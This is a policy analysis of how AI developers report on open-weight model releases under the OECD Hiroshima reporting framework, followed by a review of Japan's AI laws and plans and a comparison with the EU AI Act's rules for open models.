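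Google's approach to launches fits open release less well. Google tests a product internally, then gives it to trusted outsiders, and then opens it to a small share of its users. It could complete the first two steps with a Gemma model before publishing the weights. It could also try the model on a few users of a hosted service, but once the weights are public, it can't limit the release to a small share of users. Google did not describe a separate process for releasing open weights.

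Specific questions can help get more detail from developers, as Google's reporting on Gemma shows. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the kind of document that the EU's AI Act requires, has a field for "model dependencies". Google used it to state that Gemma 4 is not a modified version of an earlier model, and referred readers to the model cards for details of each version. Rakuten left unanswered whether Rakuten AI 3.0 is a modified version of an earlier model. Google's summary covers training data, so it does not replace an account of risks.

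### Microsoft: Phi in a list of links

Microsoft submitted the longest of these reports, at 60 pages, and mentioned its Phi models in two answers on transparency. It gave the Phi-4 model card and technical report as examples of its documentation, along with a paper on how it trained Phi-3 to be safer. Later it listed six links about Phi, two of them to collections on Hugging Face.

Microsoft did not write in these answers that the public can download Phi. A reader who knows Hugging Face would guess that this is possible. For anyone else, the best clue is the title of one of the papers, which describes Phi-3 as a language model "Locally on Your Phone".

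The links are still useful because they lead to documents about particular models, which someone choosing a model needs, and the Phi-3 paper is about safety. But a reader has to leave the report and read several technical papers to find out what Microsoft did. In the report, Microsoft did not summarise the results or explain how it decided the weights were safe to publish.

Microsoft's central AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and tested every new Phi release, according to an account of another Microsoft report by DIGIT, a technology news site. What Microsoft wrote about red-teaming could also give a different impression. The central team tests models and products designated as high-risk, while the teams that build the others generally test their own. Because Phi models are small, a reader might assume that only their developers had tested them.

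Microsoft therefore seems to have had a stronger practice than it reported to the OECD. It could have included the fact in its red-teaming answer in a dozen words.

The two long case studies in Microsoft's report covered hosted products, one a tool that drafts summaries for radiologists and the other the voice version of Copilot, the company's AI assistant. For Copilot, red teams tested both the product and the underlying model, with and without additional safeguards. A developer should also test a model without safeguards before publishing its weights. Microsoft described doing this for GPT-4o, a hosted model, but did not say whether it did the same for Phi.

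Microsoft reviews uses of AI that might seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Employees submitted 396 cases for this review in 2024, and 77% of them involved generative AI. Microsoft did not say whether any of the cases concerned the release of a Phi model. The review covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so it could apply to a general model that others will adapt.

On incidents, Microsoft gave a good example of what a host can do. A criminal group had used customers' stolen login details to get into AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold access with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft cut off the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and obtained a court order to seize a website. If the group had downloaded Phi instead, it would have needed no login details, and Microsoft would have had no access to cut off. (Phi would also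 have been a weaker model, so the group might not have wanted it.)

Microsoft added that every serious AI incident it dealt with in 2024 involved malicious use, and none came from a malfunction or harmless use. If incidents with open models follow a similar pattern, a developer can't rely on corrected versions to prevent serious ones. Microsoft did not discuss what this means for Phi.

### AI21 Labs: an open model in the answer on incidents

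AI21 Labs was the most explicit about its open release. In March 2025 it wrote in six answers that it had recently released a model "as open source". It did not name the model, but the description fits Jamba. Jamba combines a transformer, the usual design for language models, with a state-space model, which needs less memory to handle long documents.

AI21 Labs said it released Jamba openly to advance model design, which benefits researchers. It used much the same paragraph to answer questions about quite different things. When the OECD asked whether it shares information about incidents, the company answered that it publishes research, had released an open model and talks to competitors about risks. In that answer, it did not say whom users should tell if their copy of Jamba leaked a customer's data.

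AI21 Labs sells mainly to businesses, many of which want to run a model on their own machines, so its answers on monitoring matter more than most. It wrote that it regularly audits "insider usage and external usage of the models". It can audit use of a service it runs, and perhaps of one run by a cloud company that shares its records, but not use by a bank that downloaded Jamba and runs it behind a firewall. The company did not say which of these it meant.

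AI21 Labs' answers on reporting faults had a similar gap. It wrote that a dedicated team logs reported issues, which would work just as well for open models. But when the OECD asked whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities, the company answered that it publishes white papers and hires outside testers, and gave no address or form for sending reports. Paying customers presumably have someone to call, since the company trains its business customers as part of setting up their systems, but someone who downloaded the model for free may not.

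AI21 Labs described serious testing before release. It has 60 rules for how its models should behave and writes thousands of hostile prompts for each rule, in several rounds with human review. This testing helps everyone who uses the published weights unchanged. AI21 Labs did not say whether it repeats any of the tests after fine-tuning, so a customer that fine-tunes Jamba should run its own.

The company later did much better on monitoring in the Stanford index, so its thin answers to the OECD may reflect the effort it put into that report more than how it manages its models.

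### Cohere and Salesforce

Cohere, the Canadian developer of Command A, has a similar business to AI21 Labs, and the same question arises about customers who run its models themselves. Its only report, from October 2026, used version 2.0, so part of it consists of ticked boxes.

Only Cohere's written explanations could show how it treats weights that customers run, because the boxes it ticked give too little detail. For example, the OECD's form has a box for companies that set "enhanced safety measures for specific dangerous capability thresholds". An open model arguably needs a lower threshold than a hosted one, but a tick does not show whether the company uses one threshold or two.

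Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management software, answered the 2025 questions on risk evaluation as a supplier of finished products. It reviews each product's uses and audience with the team that builds it, and had run 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises by September 2024. Salesforce has published some of its XGen language models, but it mentioned XGen only as the target of a hackathon in which teams looked for weaknesses.

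Salesforce gives its business customers a full record of their prompts, the model's responses and user feedback, which they control and can use for their own monitoring. It described this as a feature of its own platform, not of a downloaded model, but the practice is worth copying. The developer of an open model could publish similar logging software with the weights. A customer could then investigate an incident and send the developer only the relevant part of the record.

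### Anthropic as a comparison

In its April 2025 report, Anthropic answered nearly every question by naming a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. It did not mention open release and had little reason to, because it hosts its main models rather than releasing their weights.

Its report, like OpenAI's, does not mention open release. Someone who read both reports in April 2025 could not have told which company would publish a large open-weight model four months later. A company whose report omits the subject may have no open models, may have some and have left them out, or may be about to release one.

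Anthropic also answers by link in its report, so the practice isn't limited to developers of open models. A linked page can give more detail than a company would write in a questionnaire, but readers in late 2026 can't be sure what the page said in April 2025.

According to Brookings, the OECD launched the framework partly to make companies' practices easier to compare. The companies' reports range from Microsoft's 60 pages to Anthropic's list of pointers. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the OECD itself found wide variation, which it blamed partly on the questionnaire's loose structure.

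### What could someone who downloads a model learn?

The table lists five practical questions for a small software firm that wanted to build a product on an open model in 2025. It shows what the firm would have found on each if it had only these companies' reports.

| Question | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | AI21 Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company publish weights? | No answer | Yes, for AlphaFold 3 | Only by following links | Yes, but the model has no name |
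| Did it test versions trained not to refuse? | Not stated | Unclear, as it does not specify its "augmentations" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which protections does a download lack? | Not stated | Not stated, though it offers separate filters | Not stated | Not stated |
| Where can outsiders report a fault? | Feedback form, disclosure page and bug bounty | Vulnerability reward programme | Security reporting portal | No address given |
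| How would someone with a copy hear of a fix? | Perhaps a public post | Perhaps a blog post | Perhaps a public warning | Perhaps a research paper |

The firm could learn a fair amount about each company's general practices, such as who approves a launch and whether outsiders help with testing. It could also find out where to report a fault to three of the four companies, but none of those three said whether it accepts reports about a copy of its model running on someone else's machine.

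The firm could not learn from the reports whether any particular set of weights was safe to build on. It also could not tell whether a developer had skipped a practice or just not reported it. If it trusted the reports too much, it might assume that OpenAI's monitoring would protect users of a downloaded model. It might also take an omission as evidence that Phi was poorly tested and reject it, even though Microsoft's central red team had tested every new release. The firm would have to read the model card before choosing, and ask the developer about anything the card left out.

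## Has Japan opposed limits on open release, and why?

Japan's government has supported open-weight models, but its main AI policy documents do not specifically reject limits on open release. The closest the government has come to objecting was in November 2026, when one of its working groups wrote, much more broadly, that it would not be appropriate to regulate AI development and use in themselves. The same group proposed binding safety rules for the most capable AI, and it is unclear how these would apply to weights that anyone can download.

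A government can fund open models and still want to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous one, so support for open models does not by itself show opposition to limits. Silence about limits is even weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody raised the subject.

| Document or programme | Date | Content relevant to publishing weights | Position on open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act | In full force since September 2025 | No ban, licence or penalty for any kind of model | Silence |
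| AI Basic Plan | December 2025 | Support for open-weight models | Active support |
| Second AI Basic Plan | July 2026 | The same support, and a promise to keep reviewing the Act | Active support |
| GENIAC | Continuing | Computing resources for developers, some of whom publish their models | Support in practice |
| Working group's outline | November 2026 | Safety rules for the most capable AI, but no regulation of development as such | General opposition to direct regulation, unclear on weights |

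### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* says the Act was needed because Japan is behind in developing and using AI and many of its people worry about the risks. The Act set up a headquarters in which the prime minister and the whole cabinet direct AI policy, and requires them to adopt a basic plan.

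The Act gives the government little power over developers, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞. Under Article 16, the government gathers information about AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights, and offers guidance and advice. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are asked to cooperate with government policy, and neither article carries a penalty.

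A Japanese developer therefore needs no permission under the Act either to publish weights or to open a hosted service. Because the Act treats the two alike, it's hard to read as a decision in favour of open release.

Article 16 is a poor fit for open weights because it deals with harm that has already happened. By the time a downloaded model has hurt somebody, copies may be widespread. At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October 2026, a member asked whether the government could use the article to demand information when harm was only likely. The government has also had trouble using its existing powers, and 日本時事新聞 reports that some companies, which the working group did not name, refused to cooperate with Article 16 surveys.

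### Open models in the two basic plans

The cabinet has given the clearest support for open models. In the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), ministers promised to "pursue open development" and to foster a trustworthy AI ecosystem that includes open-weight models, and they wanted Japan to lead a global network of this kind. The government repeated the commitment seven months later in *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which assigns the task to the Cabinet Office and four ministries.

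Neither plan sets a limit on publishing weights or a test that a model should pass first, and neither rejects such measures. The government supports open models in the chapter on developing AI and discusses danger in the chapter on governance. In the 2026 plan, it warns that AI agents could find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them without human help, and it promises to prepare for chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism. It does not discuss whether publishing weights would make either threat worse. The G7 ministers separated the subjects of open models and danger in much the same way in their May 2026 declaration.

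The word "trustworthy" leaves some room for conditions, since the government has not promised to support every release. The government also wants the Japan AI Safety Institute to get better at evaluating models, tracing them, and assessing controls such as guardrails. Officials could one day base a test for open release on this work, though tracing and guardrails tend to fail once people modify a downloaded model.

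### Guidelines, the safety institute and GENIAC

Japan's communications and economy ministries jointly publish the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. The guidelines include the Hiroshima principles and refer developers of advanced systems to the Code. A developer that follows them therefore has the same difficulty monitoring and repairing a model after an open release.

The ministries plan to publish an updated version in March 2027. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), the current draft focuses on AI agents and robots. It assigns precautions, such as giving an agent as few permissions as possible, to the developer, the provider or the user. The same division would work well for open weights, where the original developer can test the model, a hosting company can filter requests, and only the user can update a private copy.

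A separate expert group has been revising the guidelines' account of AI risks since August 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports that the group kept the secretariat's papers for its first three meetings private, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what changes it is considering.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's testing guides are voluntary too, and the institute cannot require a test or block a release. In the 2025 plan, the government promised to double the institute's staff immediately, using its British counterpart of about 200 people as the benchmark. In the 2026 plan, it added that the institute should evaluate highly capable models to help deter threats to national security. More staff would help, but the plans give the institute no right to see a model before its developer publishes the weights.

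GENIAC supports open models with resources as well as words. Rakuten AI 3.0 came out of the programme and anyone can now download it, but that does not show that the government asks recipients to publish their weights. Akimoto Yuta, an economy ministry official, gave a more general economic reason for investing in AI in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (2025), a presentation on strengthening Japan's AI development. Akimoto argued that Japan's productivity has grown about as fast as other countries', but that its companies have invested too little at home. Japan's capital stock grew by 0.66% a year between 1995 and 2022, against 1.92% in the United States. This is a good argument for subsidising computing power, but it applies equally to models whose weights are not released.

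Funding also gives the government a way to influence open release without a new law. It could require any developer that publishes a subsidised model to test a version without refusals and put the results in the model card. Even this modest condition would have added safety results to Rakuten's card, which has none. The condition would not affect developers that pay for their own computing.

### Japan's position abroad

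Japan was one of the governments that adopted the G7's shared vocabulary for open models in May 2026. The ministers adopted the text jointly, so both the vocabulary and the text's brief caution about misuse show what Japan was willing to accept, not what it argued for in the negotiations.

The OECD's paper for that meeting came closer to Japan's own reasoning. According to Digital Watch, the OECD linked openness to technological sovereignty, because a country that runs models locally can keep control of sensitive data and depend less on foreign providers. Japan makes a similar case in its basic plans, but the similarity doesn't show that Japan influenced the paper.

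By October the G7 was paying more attention to the dangers of AI. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the chair issued a statement on frontier AI safety and that a high-level group of specialists is one option. If the ministers create this group, it would be a natural place to discuss open weights.

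Japan uses the Friends Group, the countries that endorse the Hiroshima process, mainly to spread voluntary reporting. Iida Yoichi, an adviser to the communications ministry, explained this aim at a November 2025 event covered in Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*. Iida hoped to present the reporting framework to more countries at the group's March 2026 meeting and eventually make it a global standard. The theory is that companies earn trust by describing their precautions, and that trust brings them business.

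None of this is a position on open weights. In the 2026 plan, the government also wants to use the Friends Group to work more closely with Southeast Asia and the Global South, and to help countries build AI that reflects their own languages and cultures. Many of those countries can't afford to train a large model from scratch and would probably find it easier to adapt an open one, so they might not be very receptive to a Japanese campaign for strict limits.

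In the same plan, the government promises to take an active part in United Nations discussions on AI governance. That leaves open whether it would support a new UN body with oversight powers.

### The change of tone in autumn 2026

On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules. The review's working group had started two weeks earlier. It has seven members, including the chief executive of ABEJA, which publishes open-weight models.

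The working group's secretariat divided AI by capability and by type of risk. It saw a strong need for binding rules only where a highly capable system poses one of a few specified risks, and left everything else to existing laws and guidelines. In the outline of 18 November, those risks are large-scale disruption caused by cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons such as chemical or biological agents, and AI that behaves unexpectedly. The outline's stated reason is that concern about all three has grown since the start of 2026.

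日本時事新聞 lists what the group wants to put into law:

- Providers of such AI would have to take safety measures.
- They would have to report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information.
- The government could recommend safety measures and then order them.
- Companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order would face penalties.
- The AI Safety Institute would get a larger role, which the outline does not define.

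The group calls its penalties "indirect", meaning that a company that neglected safety would be punished only if it then ignored the government. By 29 November the government had settled the outline of an amendment along these lines, according to a Kyodo news agency report summarised in 新浪网's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). The working group's outline had not set the threshold for "highly capable" AI or the size of the penalties.

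This is a real change from a law without penalties, but it is not a turn against open models, since the group also wrote that Japan does not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI. Shiozaki Akihisa, the vice-minister who opened the first meeting, said that a simple debate about more or less regulation was no longer enough.

### Would the new rules reach open weights?

At the working group's first meeting, someone raised the problem of open-weight models whose developers can't be identified. Google later asked the group to apply safety standards to every company, regardless of its size, its country of origin, or whether its weights are open.

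Google also asked it to avoid duties that apply before a company offers its AI. Those two requests are hard to reconcile for open weights. If a standard applied equally to open and hosted models, but only after release, open developers would be expected to do many things they no longer could.

The outline seems to be written for hosted models. It covers "AI service providers", meaning those who offer information-processing services that use AI. A company that rents out access to an open model clearly offers such a service, but a developer that only uploads the weights may not. The Kyodo summary refers to companies that develop and operate highly capable AI, so it is also unclear whether that description includes a developer that doesn't operate any AI.

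The group would also consider how widely people in Japan use a system, so that foreign companies can tell whether the law applies to them. A company that hosts a model can count its Japanese customers, but the developer of an open model has only download counts, which are a poor guide to how many people use it.

Suppose a foreign laboratory publishes a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into hospital computers. A hosting company in Osaka offers the model to 200,000 customers, and a criminal group downloads its own copy. After the harm occurs, the government could order the hosting company to add filters or stop offering the model, which would protect against misuse by its customers. It could also ask the laboratory to take down the file, and might succeed if the laboratory does business in Japan. Neither step would affect the copy the criminals already have, which the government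 could only address through the police.

It is also unclear whether companies that build on open weights must take safety measures themselves. The group thinks the upstream provider should normally take these measures, and it is wary of placing the same burden on a company that merely builds someone else's AI into its product. But it describes that product as using AI whose safety the law already ensures. A Tokyo start-up that builds on a derivative model published anonymously on Hugging Face has no upstream provider that the government could hold responsible, so the start-up might have to take the measures itself.

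Lawmakers could settle much of this by stating that publishing the weights of a highly capable model counts as providing it. The unspecified "safety measures" could then include worst-case tests before publication. Developers would still be free to publish any model that passed.

### Why Japan has favoured openness over limits

Officials most often argue that Japan has to catch up in AI. In the 2025 plan, the government admitted that Japan invests less in AI than some countries with smaller economies. In the 2026 plan, it reported that the gap in private investment and use had grown. A country that is behind gains more from open weights than one that is ahead, because its companies can start from a strong existing model, as Rakuten seems to have done with DeepSeek's. This is a good reason to oppose a general ban on open release, but a weaker reason to oppose limits on a few exceptionally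 dangerous models, since companies could still use all the others.

The other main concern is dependence on foreign suppliers. The government wants to avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company, and to be able to choose and operate AI for itself. It calls this "AI sovereignty". *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), from the governing Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党), also uses the phrase in a chapter heading.

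The worry became more concrete in the summer of 2026, when the US government used export controls against two of Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to the general public again until 1 July, the day after the order ended. A Japanese company that had built a product on Fable 5 had no say in this. If it had used a downloaded model, its copy would have kept working.

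Open weights do not completely remove dependence on a foreign developer. The developer still decides whether to publish the next version, and any fault it left in the current one is also in the downloaded copy. If most of the best open models are Chinese, a Japanese company may just replace an American supplier with a Chinese one. Still, a company with a working copy has time to look for an alternative.

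田邉 and 新田 (2026), two analysts at the Daiwa Institute of Research, draw on the same episode in *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界* to argue for moving from rules about individual models to rules that assume the technology will spread. One of Anthropic's reasons for restoring Fable 5 was that other models had the hacking ability that had caused alarm. This reasoning applies more strongly to Japan's open models, since few of them are near the frontier. If Japan stopped its own developers from publishing models, people in Japan could download models at least as capable from abroad. This is a strong objection to Japan acting alone, but it supports an international limit as much as it supports having no limit.

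Japan already preferred to rely on existing law before the AI Promotion Act. In a February 2025 interim report, the government's advisers at AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 recommended combining existing laws with guidelines in line with the Hiroshima process. Fraud is illegal whatever tool is used, and a medical device regulator already knows more about hospitals than a new AI regulator would. This approach works best when the authorities can find the person responsible and a court can remedy the harm. It offers less protection against an anonymous attacker abroad or a harm as large as a pandemic.

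Officials and scholars also want rules that are easy to revise. The cabinet reviews its basic plan roughly every year. In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*, Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues (2026), members of the government's regulatory reform council, recommended rules that specify results instead of methods and can be revised quickly as AI changes. They expected some of the changes to add or tighten rules, so they were not calling for deregulation.

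Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026), in *透明性を起点としたAIの適正性確保に向けた提言*, make a related case for voluntary transparency. The leading countries disagree about AI governance, so they're unlikely to align their laws soon. Incentives are more flexible than laws, and the paper notes that large investors also use public information. Shareholders have filed more proposals on AI transparency since 2023. But investors care mostly about risks to the company, and if someone misuses an open-weight model, most of the harm may fall on people who own no shares in its developer.

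### The case for limits

In the 2026 plan, ministers tell organisations to try things first, learn from the results and adjust. This is Japan's usual approach, and it is sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, as they usually are with a hosted model. The best argument against applying it to open weights is that nobody can revise a release, even though the government can revise its rules every year.

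Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the danger lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. If the government makes the developer wait six months and the model proves harmless, the public loses only six months of benefits. The government can also end the delay at any time, which is a reason to lean towards waiting when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

The argument for waiting has limits. Six months without a useful model can harm a hospital or a start-up, and officials who face blame only for disasters may keep asking for more time. Waiting also achieves little if an equally capable model is already public. So the argument is strongest for a model that is clearly more capable than those people can already download, and very few Japanese models would be. A Japanese limit would mostly matter if it applied to foreign developers, but it would be hardest to enforce against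 them.

The other argument for limits is that voluntary reporting has barely covered open release. A government that relies on such reports cannot tell whether a developer tested its weights properly before publishing them.

Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers. Anthropic hosts its main models rather than releasing their weights, so strict rules on open release would affect it less than its competitors. It also suggested that a report under the Hiroshima framework should count towards a company's legal reporting duties in Japan. Such reports do not currently count. Ema Arisa of the University of Tokyo said at the Tokyo College event that a report helps a company prepare for the Act's emphasis on transparency but does not amount to compliance.

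The suggestion would save companies some paperwork and give them a better reason to report. But the questionnaire has no question on open weights, so if Japan adopted the suggestion now, a legal scheme would have the same gap as the voluntary one. The OECD or the Japanese government should add the question first.

The US has this gap too, according to the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch (2026), which reported in August that the US safety review of AI models leaves out open weights and called this a strange place to draw the line.

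### How the EU handles open models

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. An open model is exempt from both requirements if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it under a free and open-source licence. A licence that forbids commercial use, for example, does not qualify, so many models in the G7's "Weights Available AI" category would not be exempt.

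The exemption relieves developers of some paperwork, but they still have to adopt a policy on respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Many open developers avoid publishing such a summary.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models, whether or not the weights are open, must test them, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

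A rough calculation suggests that most Japanese open models probably stay below the threshold. Training takes about six calculations for each active weight and each token of training text. Rakuten AI 3.0 has 37 billion active weights. Training a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion calculations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a third of the threshold. The developer would need about 45 trillion tokens to reach it.

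| | Japan today | Japan's November 2026 outline | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Nobody, under threat of penalty | Providers of highly capable AI services used in Japan | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU |
| Where stricter rules begin | No such point | A level of capability, not yet set | Presumed above 10^25 training calculations |
| Effect of open weights | None | Not specified | Less documentation below the threshold, no relief above it |
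| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order | Up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros |

The EU's computing threshold is clear but crude. A member of Japan's working group pointed out that developers will need less computing power over time to build equally capable models, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below any fixed threshold. The member wanted to measure models' capabilities as well as computing power. That would suit open weights better if the tests included modified versions, but a company would have to run expensive tests before it knew whether the law applied to it.

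Following the Code only partly helps a Japanese developer meet the EU's rules. The French research centre CeSIA compared the questions in version 2.0 of the reporting framework with the EU's requirements. It found that 80% of the questions concern something the EU also covers, and that 58% of those match the EU's requirements strongly or partly, which is a little under half of all the questions (Ségerie and Salter, 2026, *Bridging frameworks*).

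Those figures measure how much of the questionnaire the EU's rules cover, not the reverse. Ségerie and Salter therefore recommend using evidence prepared for the EU to fill in the voluntary report. A Japanese company that starts with the voluntary report would find it less convenient to adapt it for the EU, and the report would not count as compliance with the EU's rules.

Action 11 is the most useful part of the Code for a developer below the threshold, because good data records make the EU's summary easier to write. Above the threshold, worst-case tests under Action 1 and security work under Action 6 would supply much of the evidence that European regulators want. The developer would also have to appoint a representative in the EU, which developers of open models below the threshold don't have to do.
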